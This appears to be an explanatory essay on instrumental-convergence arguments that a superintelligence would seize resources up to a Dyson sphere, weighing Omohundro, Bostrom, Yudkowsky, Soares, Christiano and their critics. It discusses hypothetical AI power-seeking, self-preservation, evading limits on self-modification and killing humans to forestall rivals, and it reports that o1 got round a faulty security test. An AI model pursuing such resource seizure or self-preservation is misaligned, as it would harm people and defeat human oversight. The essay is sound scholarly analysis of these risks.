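# Dyson spheres in arguments that an AI would seize all available resources

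## Why Omohundro and Bostrom expect an AI to want more than one planet's resources

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures most or all of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in a 1960 paper in *Science* that astronomers look for such structures as a sign of intelligent life. He reasoned that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would use a trillion times as much in under 3,000 years, and would by then need all the energy its star gives off. Dyson imagined taking Jupiter apart and spreading its mass around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, in a layer two or three metres thick. This would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. He later explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits, since a rigid shell would not hold together.

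The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Capturing all of the Sun's output for one second would provide enough energy for about 600,000 years of present consumption.

Some writers on AI risk discuss Dyson spheres because they argue that a very capable AI with almost any goal would want more energy and matter, up to the whole output of the Sun, and would leave none for Earth unless it cared about someone there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, defended the claim about leaving none for Earth in a 2024 essay. The claim that an AI would want more is older and comes mainly from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

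Omohundro and Bostrom both write about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at reaching its goals. In this literature, a system wants something if it picks the actions that lead to it, whether or not it has feelings. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal.

### Free energy and the chess robot

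The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, began with the expected utility maximizer, a model from economics of an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own measure. Omohundro claims that an AI able to rewrite itself will become such an agent even if it did not start as one, because every departure from the model makes it lose something. He imagines a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. A system that inspects its own code would find such loops and remove them. Building on work by John von Neumann and others, he presents a theorem that an agent with no weakness of this kind behaves as an expected utility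 maximizer. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same model because it is standard in the field, but says he is sceptical of arguments that optimization must produce agents that fit it.

Everything the agent does, including computing, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work, such as sunlight). With more of these it can compute longer and build more, so under the model, having more resources is better for almost any goal.

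*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that cares only about winning chess games. Faster hardware would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Nothing in its goal counts against robbery. It also has a reason to go to space, because most resources are there. Omohundro had put this more bluntly in the 2007 talk, saying "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The robot has a reason to hurry too, because whoever reaches a resource first can use it for longer and keep others away from it.

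Steve Omohundro calls an AI's tendency to acquire resources a "drive", a word that suggests more compulsion than he intends. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could, for instance, write a goal that limits resource use, but Omohundro expected the drive to persist despite such a limit. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he warns that a capable system would treat a barrier against rewriting itself as one more problem to solve. He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thinks trying to prevent it is hopeless. He would rather accept it and build human values into the systems, so that they improve themselves in the service of goals people can live with.

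None of these texts mentions a Dyson sphere. The 2007 talk mentions starlight once, as an example of energy that a weak system might want to protect from a strong one. Otherwise Omohundro speaks of fusion reactors and space exploration. The 2008 paper limits its argument about resources to the same four physical resources, and the 2013 text adds solar and fusion power only as sources that an AI would learn to use better.

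### Past one planet

Omohundro's argument implies that an agent would want more resources than it has, but doesn't establish how much more, so the agent could still stop at a large data centre. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) tried to show why it would not stop.

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an observer cannot infer what a superintelligence wants from its intelligence alone. Some of its instrumental goals are easier to guess. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. His instrumental convergence thesis is that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive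 enhancement, better technology and resources.

Bostrom rejects the objection that a superintelligence with no society around it might have no use for resources beyond the hardware needed to run its own mind. The reasoning behind the objection is that people pile up wealth largely to impress or outdo other people, and such an AI would have no one to impress or outdo.

The value of a resource depends on what its owner can do with it. With mature technology, an AI could use matter and free energy for almost any purpose, including faster thinking, more copies of itself, backups and defences. Bostrom says such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources".

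Expansion also takes little effort once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself from materials it finds on the way. After a single successful launch, the probe's descendants can settle a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there already. Even a small benefit from the extra resources could therefore justify the launch. Discounting the future does not change this. A probe launched 100 million years from now may be worth almost nothing today to an impatient agent, but the resources needed to launch it are discounted just as heavily.

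Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would harvest resources elsewhere. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better uses for the home planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also take less effort to obtain.

Bostrom gives the extreme case in a footnote, where an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each test slightly raises the probability that it has met its goal, and more resources allow more tests. Bostrom says this continues only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility. The example shows that a small goal does not by itself cap an expected utility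 maximizer's use of resources, but not that any AI told to make 32 paperclips would take the solar system apart.

His general conclusion is also limited to a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival or opposition. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks probes it can build with few resources, or the means to turn raw matter into something useful. A latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. If a superintelligence is unsure whether others of similar power exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acting in ways that Bostrom says "we do not currently fully comprehend". He claims only that the agent would pursue the convergent values somehow, and does not claim to predict its particular actions.

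In his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes a sphere of infrastructure spreading from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. His argument about resources does not involve a Dyson sphere of collectors around the Sun.

Dyson spheres appear in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a boxed estimate of the "cosmic endowment", everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. He estimates that a Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star would supply about 10²⁶ watts, and that computers running on it near the physical limit of efficiency could perform some 10⁴⁷ operations per second. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and dividing the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts by that gives a little over 10⁴⁷ per second. With up to about 10²⁰ reachable stars, each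 shining for some 10¹⁸ seconds, the total comes to at least 10⁸⁵ operations. Bostrom uses these numbers to show how much is at stake in the long-term future. In the next chapter, which largely repeats his 2012 argument, he predicts that a superintelligence would go after such resources.

### Regions the agent does not care about

The arguments so far are informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned them into a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They set out to show that under very general assumptions "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources".

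The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there, and its actions can use up resources or yield new ones. At the end the agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores. It always follows a plan with the highest possible total.

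An AI is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. If humans live there, the AI gives their survival no weight for or against, so it has no reason to harm them as an end in itself. That doesn't settle whether it has a reason to leave their region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer with the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may need resources up front but never leaves the agent with fewer than it put in, and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy. Dyson's figures fit the same pattern on a larger scale. Rearranging Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years, and the Sun will shine for billions of years more.

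The main theorem covers an agent that is indifferent to what happens in the human region. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the rest of the universe using nothing from that region. If taking resources from the human region would make possible a plan elsewhere that scores higher than *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the gap between the best and worst states of the region by the agent's own scoring. If the plan elsewhere scores more than *u* + Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. If the gain over *u* is smaller than Δ, the theorem does not settle what the agent will do.

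These proofs show only that every optimal plan includes at least one resource-gathering action in the region. Building one solar panel in a desert would satisfy that, so the proofs don't establish that an AI would "seize all available resources". A toy example, the Bit Universe, supports a stronger conclusion. Each region there is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, or it can spend a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to one region and the others start with enough 0s to fix, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one, because if two bits were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to improve its score somewhere else.

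Even if the agent values the region, it does not leave it alone. It sets bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who lived there and liked the old arrangement would lose it in either case.

This result follows partly from the Bit Universe's assumptions that every unburned bit is fuel, that burning it uses up no other resources, and that there is always a use for the energy. How closely the real Earth resembles such a region depends on how much an agent would use up in extracting Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that this would be small relative to the gain, because a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre stores about 10⁸ joules, roughly ten days' worth. They also point out that abundant energy elsewhere would not by itself give an agent a reason to leave Earth's alone, because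 the agent could take both.

They acknowledge the model's simplifications. The agent always finds the best plan, which is close to omniscience, and it is not part of the world it acts on. The regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources. The model treats other agents only as parts of the environment whose reactions the agent can predict, so it leaves out the rivals that Bostrom thought might change the result.

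### How far "almost any goal" carries

Philosophers have objected to the words "almost any goal". One complaint is that the thesis is true only because it is so weak. Extra options cannot make the best available option worse if gaining them has no drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, states this as an inequality: if all the plans in Π₁ are still available in the larger set Π₂, with their values unchanged and no drawbacks to the expansion, the best expected value in Π₂ is at least as high as in Π₁. Nobody disputes this, but acquiring resources in practice takes time and may provoke a response. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 paper on Bostrom's thesis, similarly criticizes definitions of power that assume gaining it has no drawbacks, since they make the thesis easy to prove and uninteresting.

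Tarsney replies that even the simple results help show what risks an agent would accept to gain power. He models an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position extends that range in every direction compared with another, any agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes does strictly better in the stronger position and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, though Tarsney notes that the idea of a resource that helps with *every* end is an idealization.

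Gallow's main result is more damaging. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices instrumental reason then favours. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and choosing options that leave more choices open later, but does not list one towards acquiring resources. If desires attach at random to whole possible worlds, a world with a Dyson sphere starts out no more attractive than a world without one. The sphere's collectors become attractive only because of what they let the agent do next.

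There are two replies to Gallow. The first is that Gallow's setup picks desires at random, so how much an agent likes one world is no guide to how much it likes another, whereas agents with real goals tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that counts paperclips values a world with 1,001 of them slightly above a world with 1,000, and the number it can make depends on matter and energy. The second is that a bias towards keeping choices open already covers much of what Omohundro meant, since stored energy keeps many kinds of choices open. Neither reply restores Bostrom's full list, but they make the absence of resources from Gallow's list a weaker objection than it first seems.

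Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the formal results, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, do not support the conclusions about catastrophe that people draw from them. Tarsney agrees that these results rest on narrow assumptions, such as separate regions with particular rules for how resources grow, so he drops those assumptions. He considers any finite sequence of choices and a final goal drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. An agent in this setting is still more likely to choose a position that offers all of the alternative's possibilities and more.

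But the generality limits what the thesis can predict. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict such choices for agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and then draws evenly from the other nine. Another lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster takes the first option and rules the disaster out. An agent that cares about a single prize takes the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of the prize instead of 1 in 9. Which option offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the thesis was supposed to let us ignore.

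The problem is smaller when more power is at stake. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, is attractive to almost every expected utility maximizer, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. An AI that could enclose the Sun unopposed would have close to this much power. Tarsney thinks convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many powerful agents who keep one another in check. Bostrom drew a similar distinction between a singleton and an agent with rivals.

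Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Tarsney, writing a year earlier, does not claim to establish it in that form. His results concern goals drawn at random, and he does not argue that training resembles a random draw. Real systems might predictably end up with values that make them avoid power. But he says that even odds that the first superintelligent agent seeks power "would be more than enough to worry about". He thinks a more useful number would be the chance that such an agent tries for power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves that calculation to others, because it needs a well-motivated account of which goals the agent is likely to have.

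## Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on why Earth would not be left its sunlight

Some people agree that AIs will go after the resources of space and find this reassuring. They reason that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects AIs to compete with humans for land only until they find much better energy in space, after which he thinks they may leave most of Earth to humans. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for the premise in a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, saying AIs would realise that most resources are "out there in space", since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

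Yudkowsky says that effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want to speed up AI development, argue that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the Solar System is so big. He replied in a September 2024 Twitter thread, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. According to Yudkowsky, the tweet that prompted his thread rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about humans and relied only on the Solar System's size.

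### The price of Earth's sunlight

Sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*² by the time it reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d* = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*r*², where *r* = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres. It therefore intercepts a fraction π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² of the sunlight, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Earth gets about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

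An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would lose the fraction of the Sun's energy that passed through the hole. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault wouldn't miss that amount, but that doesn't mean he would send it to anyone who asked.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to argue that having ample resources doesn't give someone a reason to spend them on a particular thing. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but says that "if he wanted to" is "doing almost all of the work" in that sentence and the $170 billion very little. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than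 that. An AI that doesn't care about Earth is in the same position. It would lose a little energy by leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight, and it would gain nothing it wants from the hole pointing at Earth.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this for the indifferent agent in their model. Even if the AI captured only 99 per cent of the Sun's light and let the rest escape evenly, Earth would get 1 per cent of its usual sunlight. Earth would get all of it only if the sphere had a gap that followed the planet round its orbit.

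Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* was also posted, thought Arnault was a poor example. He does give to charity, around $100 million by one reader's estimate. Another reader pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Both objections assume that Arnault has some wish to help people or respect for what belongs to them. Yudkowsky assumes an AI with neither, so the objections do not refute his narrow point, but they do raise the question of whether a real AI would be so indifferent. One reader complained that the essay did not engage with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued in other discussions that a superintelligence might care about people a little.

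Yudkowsky adds a calculation to show that the size of the Solar System matters little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The equivalent of that power's share of the Sun's whole output would be about a thirtieth of a cent of Arnault's wealth. The calculation leaves out the far greater energy needed to grow food, but it still supports his point that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a small part of one planet's energy.

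### Why at least one AI would take everything

An AI that stopped at a few gigawatts would never build a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes some AI would not stop, and he gives four reasons to expect one. He argues at length that developers replace unambitious systems and that training on hard problems rewards persistence. He only sketches the other two reasons, which are more technical, "with some hesitation", because he has found that people misread them and then think they have refuted the whole case.

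Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen startups would carry on. He compares this to how some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, while others, like Elon Musk, keep going. The only solution he mentions is an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

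Competition favours AIs that get more done, but customers pay for finished tasks, and a developer would consider an AI that seized a power station a failure. Commercial pressure therefore works against AIs that openly grab resources, though perhaps not against those that wait until nobody can stop them. We cannot tell from the profit motive whether training produces AIs of that kind.

The argument about training starts from o1, a model OpenAI trained by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learned to notice its errors, back up and try other routes, which Yudkowsky calls "going hard". In 2024, for example, o1 got round a faulty security test by restarting the broken target with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI could solve the kinds of problem AI companies advertise they will solve, such as curing cancer or ageing, without this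 persistence. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no emotions. Someone could build a version that lets its opponent have a pawn when it is sure to win, but he says it would be no simpler.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a counterexample. It maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it often gave away points when it was ahead, without needing a special mechanism to do so. AlphaGo was still pursuing its goal as hard as it could, since it gave up points when that made the win safer, but the goal did not require as many points as possible. AlphaGo and Stockfish also confine their efforts to the board. Stockfish never tries to get a faster computer, because it searches only through chess moves. An AI can be extremely persistent about a goal that needs few resources. The same may be true of o1, since a model that restarts a broken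 target to finish a security exercise may have no further goal once the exercise is over. Its behaviour is a reason to doubt that AIs will give up when they meet an obstacle, but only weak evidence that any of them has an unlimited goal.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that many clever people don't want to rule the universe. He answers that nobody has ever offered it to them, so their modesty is weak evidence of what they would do if someone did. The same is true of AIs that behave modestly today, because none of them has had the chance to take a large share of the world's resources. Humanity as a whole has also been far more ambitious than most of its members. Many people were content to live in peasant huts, but over the centuries the species spread across the land and worked out why the stars burn.

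One of the two sketched arguments is about satisficers, agents that accept any plan whose expected utility is high enough. Building an expected utility maximizer could be such a plan, and might even take the least effort, just as a lazy person might like to have hard-working servants. An AI designed to be content with enough could therefore build a maximizer or rewrite itself into one. This shows that a threshold doesn't guarantee restraint, but not that the AI would choose this plan over the others that meet the threshold.

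In the other sketch, training gives an AI a messy collection of perhaps a hundred goals. Yudkowsky thinks a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort, so at least one of the hundred probably has no limit. If the AI can always do slightly better on that goal by using another erg (a ten-millionth of a joule), it has a reason to enclose the Sun, even if the other ninety-nine goals need almost no energy.

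This argument works only if none of the AI's other goals weighs against the project. An AI with a hundred messy goals might also have one that favours leaving humans alone, and the argument gives no reason to expect the unlimited goal but not the friendly one. It also assumes that training produces stable goals that the AI trades off against one another like an expected utility maximizer, an assumption Tarsney doubts.

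### What would happen to Earth

Heat from an AI's machines could make Earth uninhabitable before the AI built anything around the Sun. *Welfare biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the effects. Machines that released 1 per cent as much heat as Earth receives in sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. That much heat is nearly a hundred times humanity's present energy use. Machines on Earth that used 1 per cent of the Sun's output would destroy the surface within days. An AI that wanted that much power would have to put most of its equipment in space, where it could keep adding surface area to radiate heat.

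Yudkowsky then considers a swarm of mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. They estimated that self-expanding industry could dismantle Mercury in 31 years. Because the growth is exponential, Earth would lose almost no sunlight for the first 27 years and nearly all of it in the last two or three. Yudkowsky expects Earth's surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

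That forecast leaves out the heat from the swarm. An AI that uses its energy near the Sun must eventually radiate all of it away as infrared. If this heat spread evenly, Earth would receive as much power as it does now, and a black ball at Earth's distance would settle at about 5 °C. If the AI sent a third of the energy elsewhere, the ball would cool to around −20 °C. Plants can't photosynthesise with infrared, so most life would die either way, but the planet would not approach the temperature of empty space unless the AI exported or stored nearly all the energy it collected.

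A swarm outside Earth's orbit would instead warm the planet, because sunlight would still reach Earth and the collectors would add heat from all around. Peters (2025) modelled this for solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives his result for a complete swarm as 140 °C of warming. He also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. An article in pv magazine puts the coverage of this partial swarm at 22 per cent. It also reports that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, which is too optimistic for a complete sphere, since Peters says that Earth would need a system to control its temperature.

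Leaving a gap for Earth would not be enough either, because the infrared from the AI's collectors would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it carefully. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, mention this problem in a note to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly, Earth would get its normal sunlight through the gap and about the same amount of power again as infrared. Doubling the incoming energy raises a planet's absolute temperature by a factor of about 1.19, the fourth root of two, which for Earth means an increase of more than 50 °C.

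Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would also be harder than the figure of $77 suggests. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that the AI would lose about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its collecting area if each collector moved aside as it passed between the Sun and Earth, and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ if it kept a whole ring clear. As a share of Arnault's fortune, the larger loss would be about $7 million. But these estimates treat the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so at Mercury's distance the light on its way to Earth fills a patch about 860,000 kilometres across. A ring of that width would take up 0.7 per cent of the sphere, equivalent to more than $1 billion of Arnault's fortune. Collectors in ordinary orbits could not stay out of the ring, because every orbit round the Sun passes through the plane of Earth's orbit. The AI could recover most of the loss by placing collectors further out to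 catch the light that misses Earth. The fraction 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore the smallest possible loss, and the actual loss would depend on the design.

An AI might also use the Sun as material. Yudkowsky and Soares mention proposals to lift matter out of the star and fuse it in power plants that capture almost all the energy. Overcoming the Sun's gravity to take it all apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years, so sunlight alone could not power the work quickly. If an AI did so by fusing the matter it extracted, Earth would lose its source of light.

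### The argument in the 2025 book

Chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the same question, which the *Resources for Chapter 5* page phrases as "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" The book and its supplement put more weight on Earth itself than the 2024 essay did. The AI will start out here, surrounded by oceans it could boil off to cool its computers and matter it could turn into space probes. Sparing all this would delay the AI, and the longer it waits, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. A *Book review* on the site I'd Rather Be Writing summarises the book's scenario, in which an AI called Sable builds fusion plants until Earth is too hot for people, which does not require a Dyson sphere.

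Yudkowsky and Soares keep the essay's argument about the Sun but replace Arnault with more everyday examples. Hardly anyone keeps forty-one stones in the house, and most people don't feed the nearest anthill, though both would be easy. In the supplement, they write that a superintelligence would not spare even the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need unless it cared about the result "more than every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts".

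This overstates how strongly an AI would have to prefer human survival. An AI with the whole Sun's output could free 800 gigawatts by canceling its least important project rather than its most important one. If each extra gigawatt is worth less to it than the one before, a very weak preference for human survival might be enough to make it give up that power. If every gigawatt is worth the same, as it might be to an AI that simply counts paperclips, the preference would have to be as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares say. An AI with no preference for human survival would not give up the power in either case.

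Reviewers have mostly attacked earlier steps in the book's argument. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven and says the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The sunlight argument assumes two of these points, since it begins with an AI that doesn't care about people and that nobody can stop from building around the Sun.

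Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence. They wrote the review for the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and say at the start that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Their objection is fair when applied to the claim that training will produce an AI with unlimited goals and no concern for people, because that is a prediction about machine learning and neither Arnault's $77 nor the anthill is evidence for it. The objection does not apply to the claim that an indifferent AI would give up nothing for Earth, which follows from what indifference means.

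## Whether a trace of kindness would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight assumes an indifferent AI, as Nate Soares had a year earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares wrote that even if such an AI left the biosphere unburned, Earth would freeze once the AI "wraps the sun in a dyson sphere or otherwise rips it apart". He also gave a reason for an AI to kill people that is unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, and killing them may be easier than guarding against its arrival.

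Soares only briefly addressed the objection that an AI might care about people a little. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its makers intend. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had skipped the deciding question.

### How little an AI would gain

Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from saving time. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and he thinks keeping Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. If AI advances as fast as people at MIRI expect, he thinks the delay would be only hours or days.

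If the expansion of the universe carries the reachable galaxies away over about five billion years, an AI that starts a month late loses only roughly one part in 60 billion of them, or 1/(12 × 5 × 10⁹). Christiano considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with this loss. He says the same of the danger from a second superintelligence, at least for a very powerful AI, which could make people harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

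With costs this low, he argues, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to protect the environment, and would spend more than that to treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

All of this is consistent with Yudkowsky's point about Bernard Arnault's $77. Christiano disagrees about how likely an AI is to have no wish at all to give up so small a share of its resources. Soares replied that he had meant to cover only the case of an indifferent AI, and added a note to the post to make this clearer.

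### Why an AI might care a little

In another exchange with Soares in 2023, Christiano argued that an AI might be at least slightly kind. By "kindness" he means caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans collectively would spend well over a millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it strange to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we can observe.

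Competition would do little to remove kindness this small, because an agent that gives up a trillionth of its resources is at almost no disadvantage against its rivals. Whether a mind has such kindness therefore depends mostly on accidents in how it formed, and a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Yudkowsky used the same premise, that an AI would have many messy preferences, to argue that at least one of its goals would have no limit.

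One objection is that humans are a single example, and any species might mistake its own quirks for universal traits. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake with art, since we would ask whether AIs will like art only because we like it ourselves. But any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI will spare it. This removes one source of bias, but humans are still a single example, and they were shaped by evolution rather than machine learning.

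Christiano thinks machine learning gives at least as much reason to expect kindness. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and then reward them for being helpful and appearing kind. Yudkowsky expects this to produce something that resembles kindness during training but not afterward, much as a taste for sugar and fat led humans to ice cream.

Yudkowsky also has a longer argument, which Christiano summarises as a list of about ten accidents that made humans kind. For example, our ancestors traded favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts, and they used empathy to predict other people. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's history would contain few of these accidents. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because it shows that kindness has many possible sources and other minds would have sources of their own. If ten independent influences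 of similar size add up, the total varies only about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single influence would, so humans are unlikely to be an outlier. If kindness needed all ten, however, the probabilities would multiply, and if each had an even chance, the chance of getting all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Christiano thinks the influences look additive, but nobody has tested this judgement about human history.

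Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and had little time to revise them afterwards. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could eventually remove any kindness that hurts its performance. Christiano accepted this for cases where kindness is a serious handicap in training, but doubted that it usually would be.

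### Pseudokindness

Soares replaced Christiano's word "kindness" with "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" implied too much else. He agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in just the right way, those people might well enjoy their future, but he doubted that an AI would find that way.

Soares thinks most versions of "caring about the preferences of weak agents" would not keep people around in a form they would recognise. An AI could satisfy the preferences people state, those they reveal by their choices, or those they would have after long reflection. If it granted everyone wishes, only the most careful people might still be alive and well afterwards. It is unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the baby should grow up.

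Soares also doubts that humans are pseudokind. If we met a young alien species, he thinks we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that share more of his values. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise end the suffering of wild animals and so change nature deeply. An AI that preserved humanity in this way would end up with a facsimile, which Soares counts as killing us. Even if sparing people took only a trillionth of the AI's resources, the AI would use that trillionth for something else if it saw a slightly better use close by.

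Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes noticing when help is unwelcome. If humans tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and its members hated the plan, most people would try something else. Some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but he considers them unusual. A helper can respect others' independence without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that anyone worried about misjudging an alien's preferences can leave the alien alone.

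Soares said he was more worried about creatures that approve of every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager might if given the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them. He thought the arguments supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this outcome.

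Christiano has the stronger argument about bare survival. Most people want to stay alive, and their words and actions show it, so almost any reading of their preferences would include survival. Soares's examples are more convincing about what would happen to the survivors. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a more serious problem for survival. He said that an AI might, on reflection, extend its concern to all minds that could exist and see no reason to favour those that already do. Such an AI could replace people with beings it likes better and think it was being kind.

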